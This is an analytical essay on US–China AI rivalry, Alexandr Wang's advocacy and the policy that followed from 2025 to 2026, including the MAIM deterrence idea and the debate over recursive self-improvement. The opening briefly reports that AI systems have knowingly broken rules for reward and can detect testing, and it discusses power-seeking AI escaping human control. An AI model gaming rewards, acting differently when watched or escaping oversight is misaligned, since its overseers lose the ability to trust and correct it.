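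There is some direct evidence for the third danger. Current AI systems have knowingly broken rules to get a reward, and they can often tell when someone is testing them. It is uncertain whether much more capable systems would escape control. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also quote a 2025 paper that Wang co-wrote, which warns that fear of losing could push officials to accept a "double-digit risk of losing control".

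Amodei's answer to this is close to Aschenbrenner's argument that a comfortable lead leaves time for safety work. He told ChinaTalk that he too worries about a race, especially one in which the two countries are "neck and neck at every stage", and he sees export controls as a way to prevent that.

The disagreement is about whether the leader in AI would use its lead to slow down. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has said it wants dominance and has shown little concern about keeping superintelligence under control. Wang had told Albergotti that leadership came before safety. A lead makes caution possible, but a government that believes it is fighting a war will probably use its lead for other purposes.

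### Competition, race, arms race, war

Much of this argument is confused because people use four words interchangeably even though they mean different things. The facts best support the mildest of the four.

*Competition* means that each side wants to do better than the other. It needs no finish line, and both sides can gain from it. The United States and China plainly compete in AI, over models, chips, talent and foreign customers such as Qatar.

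A *race* also needs a finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that nobody speaks of a GDP race, because there is no level of GDP at which a country has won. AGI could be a finish line if the first to reach it gained a decisive advantage. Several American companies are openly trying to get there first, and some Chinese companies share that aim. Washington has declared a race, but Beijing's published plans describe something else. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, call the term a misnomer. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) disagrees and sees two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers.

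In an *arms race*, each state builds up its military because the other does. The United States and China are both buying military AI, in roughly equal amounts by CSET's estimate for 2020. The Pentagon's budget request for AI more than doubled between 2021 and 2024 while officials and contractors warned about China, so it is fairly clear that the United States is reacting to China. It is harder to establish that China is reacting to the United States, because purchasing records don't show why an army bought something. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country yet has the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales, even allowing some of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to go to China. "Arms race" is a reasonable description of part of military AI, but a poor one of Wang's five requests, none of which was for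 weapons.

*War* means organized violence between states, and the United States and China are not at war. Wang has used "AI war" in two senses. In his 2023 testimony, he was often talking about wars that armies would fight with AI and how to prepare for them. In Doha, he was talking about whose technology other countries would buy. A reader of The Washington Post who did not scan the QR code could not tell which he meant.

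## What the government did and what Wang said next, 2025 to 2026

Trump signed an order on AI on 23 January 2025, two days after the ad ran. The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan. They published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July, with more than 90 actions for federal agencies.

The administration's language was close to Wang's, but the details of its policies matched his letter less well. Judging by the orders, plans and budgets it published up to early 2026, it did not fully carry out any of his five steps.

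| Wang's step | Main federal action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Move AI money to compute and data, and outspend China | New Energy Department programmes for scientific data and computing | Not met |
| Task force on rules affecting the AI workforce | General review of rules that hinder AI | Partly met |
| Agencies "fully AI-ready" by 2027 | White House guidance of April 2025 on agencies' use of AI | Partly met |
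| Plan for the world's cheapest energy | National Energy Dominance Council and faster permits | Partly met |
| Rules by sector, and tests of advanced models | Testing by NIST's AI center | Partly met |

### The five steps in practice

The government put some money toward compute and data. The tax and spending law of July 2025 gave the Energy Department $150 million to clean and organize its laboratories' scientific data for AI, and to begin work on "self-improving" AI models for science. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, meant to connect the department's supercomputers and datasets in one research platform. The department announced $320 million in related investments the next month.

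These sums are small compared with the $2.8 billion a year for civilian AI research, and the administration never adopted Wang's 60/30/10 split or a target for outspending China. It also did not cut research on algorithms to pay for the change. Trump's 2026 budget request would have cut the National Science Foundation, a main funder of university computer science, by more than half, but would have left AI funding largely intact. Congress rejected most of the cut.

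On the workforce, Trump created a task force in April 2025, but it dealt with AI education in schools. Under the Action Plan, agencies were to find and remove rules that hinder AI, and in September the White House science office asked the public to identify such rules. That review could cover labour rules, but it started eight months after Wang asked for an immediate one.

Scale AI got some relief on labour rules. In May 2025 the Labor Department stopped applying a Biden-era test that made it harder to classify workers as contractors. That same month, TechCrunch reported that the department had dropped an investigation into Scale AI's pay practices. No public evidence connects either decision to the letter.

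The White House budget office did the most towards the third step. In April 2025 it told each agency to have a chief AI officer, and gave the large ones 180 days to publish a strategy for using AI. Agencies had a year to put safeguards on "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about benefits. The guidance covers data quality but sets no date by which an agency must be "AI-ready". Cleaning up decades of records is also much harder than publishing a strategy.

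Trump had announced the energy council in November 2024, so Wang could name it in his letter. In February 2025 Trump set it up by executive order and gave it 100 days to advise on raising energy production. Later orders sped up permits for large data centres and set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. But average household electricity prices rose by about 5% in 2025, and the July law phased out tax credits for new wind and solar plants, which are among the cheapest and quickest to build.

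The administration took up only the part of the fifth step about testing. In June 2025 it renamed the AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center tests models for national security risks and drafts guidance on how to test them. American developers take part voluntarily. In September 2025 the center found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. Wang had also wanted agency heads to look for places where new rules might be necessary, but the Action Plan told them mainly to look for rules to remove.

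### Did the ad have any influence?

There is no direct evidence that the letter influenced government policy. Neither Trump's January order nor the Action Plan mentions Scale AI, and much of what the letter asked for was already under way. The Republican Party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order on AI, and Biden had signed an order on 14 January 2025 to open federal land to AI data centres.

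Any influence Scale AI had most plausibly came through Michael Kratsios, a former managing director at the company who became head of the White House science office and was one of the three officials who signed the Action Plan. But Trump chose him in December 2024, a month before the ad, and he did not need the ad to know the company's position. He also already held these views when Scale AI hired him, having promoted a national AI strategy as the country's chief technology officer in Trump's first term.

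Other companies asked for much the same things as Wang. In its March 2025 submission for the Action Plan, OpenAI called for more energy and transmission lines, faster adoption of AI by agencies, digitized government records, and light federal regulation that would override state laws. It also asked for things that Wang's letter left out, including the freedom to train models on copyrighted material. The White House received more than 10,000 submissions, so agreement between the plan and any one of them is weak evidence of influence.

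The government adopted none of the requests that only Wang had made: the 60/30/10 split, the task force on workforce rules and the 2027 deadline. It acted on requests that many companies shared. One possible exception is the Action Plan's section on scientific datasets, which calls high-quality data "a national strategic asset" and warns that adversaries have raced ahead in collecting it. That sounds much like Scale AI, although scientists had been asking for better public datasets for years.

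The company's defence business grew considerably in the meantime:

- In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit chose Scale AI to lead Thunderforge, a project to build AI agents for military planning, with Microsoft and Anduril as partners.
- In August 2025 the Army awarded it a research contract worth up to $99 million.
- In September 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed the $100 million agreement that grew to $500 million in 2026.

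The dollar figures are maximum contract values, not revenue. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon also gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. The market for military AI was growing across the industry, regardless of Scale's ad.

### "Superintelligence Strategy"

Six weeks after the ad, Wang published a paper with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. "Superintelligence Strategy" suggests that aiming to win outright is dangerous.

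The paper's central idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country seems close to a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds. If that country keeps control of the system, it can dominate them, and if it loses control, they may die along with everyone else.

They also have the means to do it. They could begin with spying, then use covert cyberattacks to corrupt a training run. If those failed, they could attack the power supply and finally bomb the data centres, which are too large to hide. Each country knows that its rivals can do this, so none tries to gain a monopoly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this roughly describes the current situation. To keep it stable, they want governments to state how they would respond at each stage and to build data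 centres away from cities.

The blogger thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, accepts the premise that superintelligence threatens "the power of everyone not developing it". But MAIM is a shakier deterrent than nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can respond afterwards, whereas under MAIM a government must act before its rival succeeds, using uncertain intelligence about the rival's software. There is also no agreed point at which ordinary AI progress becomes a bid for domination. A government that waits too long cannot undo the result, but striking too early may start the war it wanted to avoid.

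Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose a crash programme for the same reason. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for AGI. The three argue that such a plan assumes China would not interfere. They say China would see the desert complex by satellite, try to steal its work and, if that failed, sabotage it. An American attempt to make the country permanently secure could then cause a crisis while the United States was still vulnerable.

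This argument is hard to reconcile with the ad's single sentence. If a decisive victory would provoke an attack, "America must win the AI war" is bad advice in Aschenbrenner's sense of winning. The paper is much more consistent with Wang's letter, which asked for cheap energy, organized data and wider use of AI. The paper likewise favours economic and military competition short of a monopoly, including more chip manufacturing at home and more drones. Wang could hold both positions if "winning" meant staying ahead, but the ad did not say so. A Chinese official who read both the ad and the paper might reasonably have wondered which one to believe.

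### From Scale AI to Meta

Wang kept to the milder meaning that spring. In April 2025 he urged the House Energy and Commerce Committee to set one federal standard for AI instead of leaving companies to follow a different law in each state. He argued for American leadership again at CSIS in May.

In June Wang said China was ahead in data. The claim had some basis, since the Chinese government had designated seven cities as data-labelling bases the year before. But the designations do not show that the data is good, and Wang still ran a company that sold data labelling.

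Wang left that job the same month. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*), and Mark Zuckerberg made him Meta's first chief AI officer and head of its Superintelligence Labs. He was now in a race between companies as well as countries, competing directly with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The essay of November 2026

On 22 November 2026 Wang published an essay on X titled "Superintelligence is Arriving". Two days earlier Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Specialists in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, confirmed the proof the next day (Sola, 2026, *La superintelligence arrive*). Wang called building an atomic bomb "a homework problem" by comparison.

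Wang reasons from the proof that if AI can help solve a problem this hard, its limits in other fields are now "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" rather than raw intelligence. He concludes that models will then be able to automate AI research. Each generation could design a better one, which is known as recursive self-improvement, and Wang finds it "hard to imagine a world where humanity can maintain control" if that process is "fully unconstrained". He finds it equally hard to imagine people controlling a system a thousand times more capable than they are in every field.

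Sola doubts the first step because success in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, may not carry over to health policy, which has to work on real people and institutions. He adds that self-improving AI would still depend on energy, chips and experiments, and that nobody has demonstrated an unlimited loop. These are good reasons to expect uneven progress, but they are less reassuring about AI research, where programs can run and score many of the experiments. A loop also would not have to be unlimited to move too fast for people to supervise.

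Wang criticized "lazy thinking" in the industry that treats superintelligence as inevitable and how to build it safely as the only question left. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote. He urged companies to prioritize safety, alignment and security alongside technical progress, according to The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026).

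Press coverage does not support the claim, made in some online summaries, that Wang wants an immediate ban on recursive self-improvement. Faisal (2026), in *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving*, states that the essay "does not call for a halt", though he was writing for a minor outlet. Neither Lichtenberg nor Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, quotes any call for a ban, which would have been the obvious headline. The phrase "fully unconstrained" also suggests that Wang wants recursive self-improvement constrained and could accept some of it. The mistake may come from the politicians who quoted him, several of whom did want a ban.

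He doesn't mention China in any of these reports either. This is a notable change, since he had brought up China in nearly every public argument since 2023, although the reports may have left out such remarks.

### How people responded

The post had more than 8 million views within half a day, according to The Next Web, and alarmed people on both sides of American politics. Jon Favreau, once Barack Obama's chief speechwriter, called it "madness", with an expletive, and wanted elected officials to stop the labs from handing control to machines. Lichtenberg reports that the conservative commentator Megyn Kelly asked how many more such warnings it would take.

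In Congress, Senator Cory Booker called for reining in "the race to recursive self-improvement". Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona used the essay to argue for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She co-sponsors the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to Faisal, the bill would freeze the training and release of models built with at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department had written safety rules. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, was built with about twice that many, so the freeze would cover every leading model. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, with up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations. It had not cleared committee by late November.

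Wang answered that his point was that "this path is not inevitable". He said Meta had delayed its Muse models by months over safety, and he cited Zuckerberg's call for all labs to spend most of their compute on serving customers rather than on self-improving AI. His argument deserves the same caution as his requests for data spending in 2025, because Meta makes its money from products that billions of people use, and that limit would restrict it less than a rival betting on automated research. Zuckerberg had also rejected a coordinated slowdown when Dario Amodei and Sam Altman proposed one, and Meta still expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026.

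Faisal writes that the head of Meta's superintelligence effort had never before said publicly that humanity might lose control. Wang had said something close to it in "Superintelligence Strategy", before he joined Meta. His ranking of leadership above safety changed more clearly. By November 2026 he was asking for equal urgency on both, and he feared losing to AI itself.

### Trump and Xi

Slowing AI development is easier for one country if the other does too, and the United States and China had agreed on very little. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but this did not restrict the development of AI itself.

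Trump was due to receive Xi at the White House in late September 2026. Eleven days before the planned visit, Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that warnings from the heads of American labs were shaping US policy, and that their Chinese counterparts were not writing anything similar. The same month, Ansari and 40 other members of the House asked Trump to lead an international effort on AI safety. China was to host the APEC summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen in November, where the two leaders could meet again. It is unclear what, if anything, they agreed about AI on either occasion.
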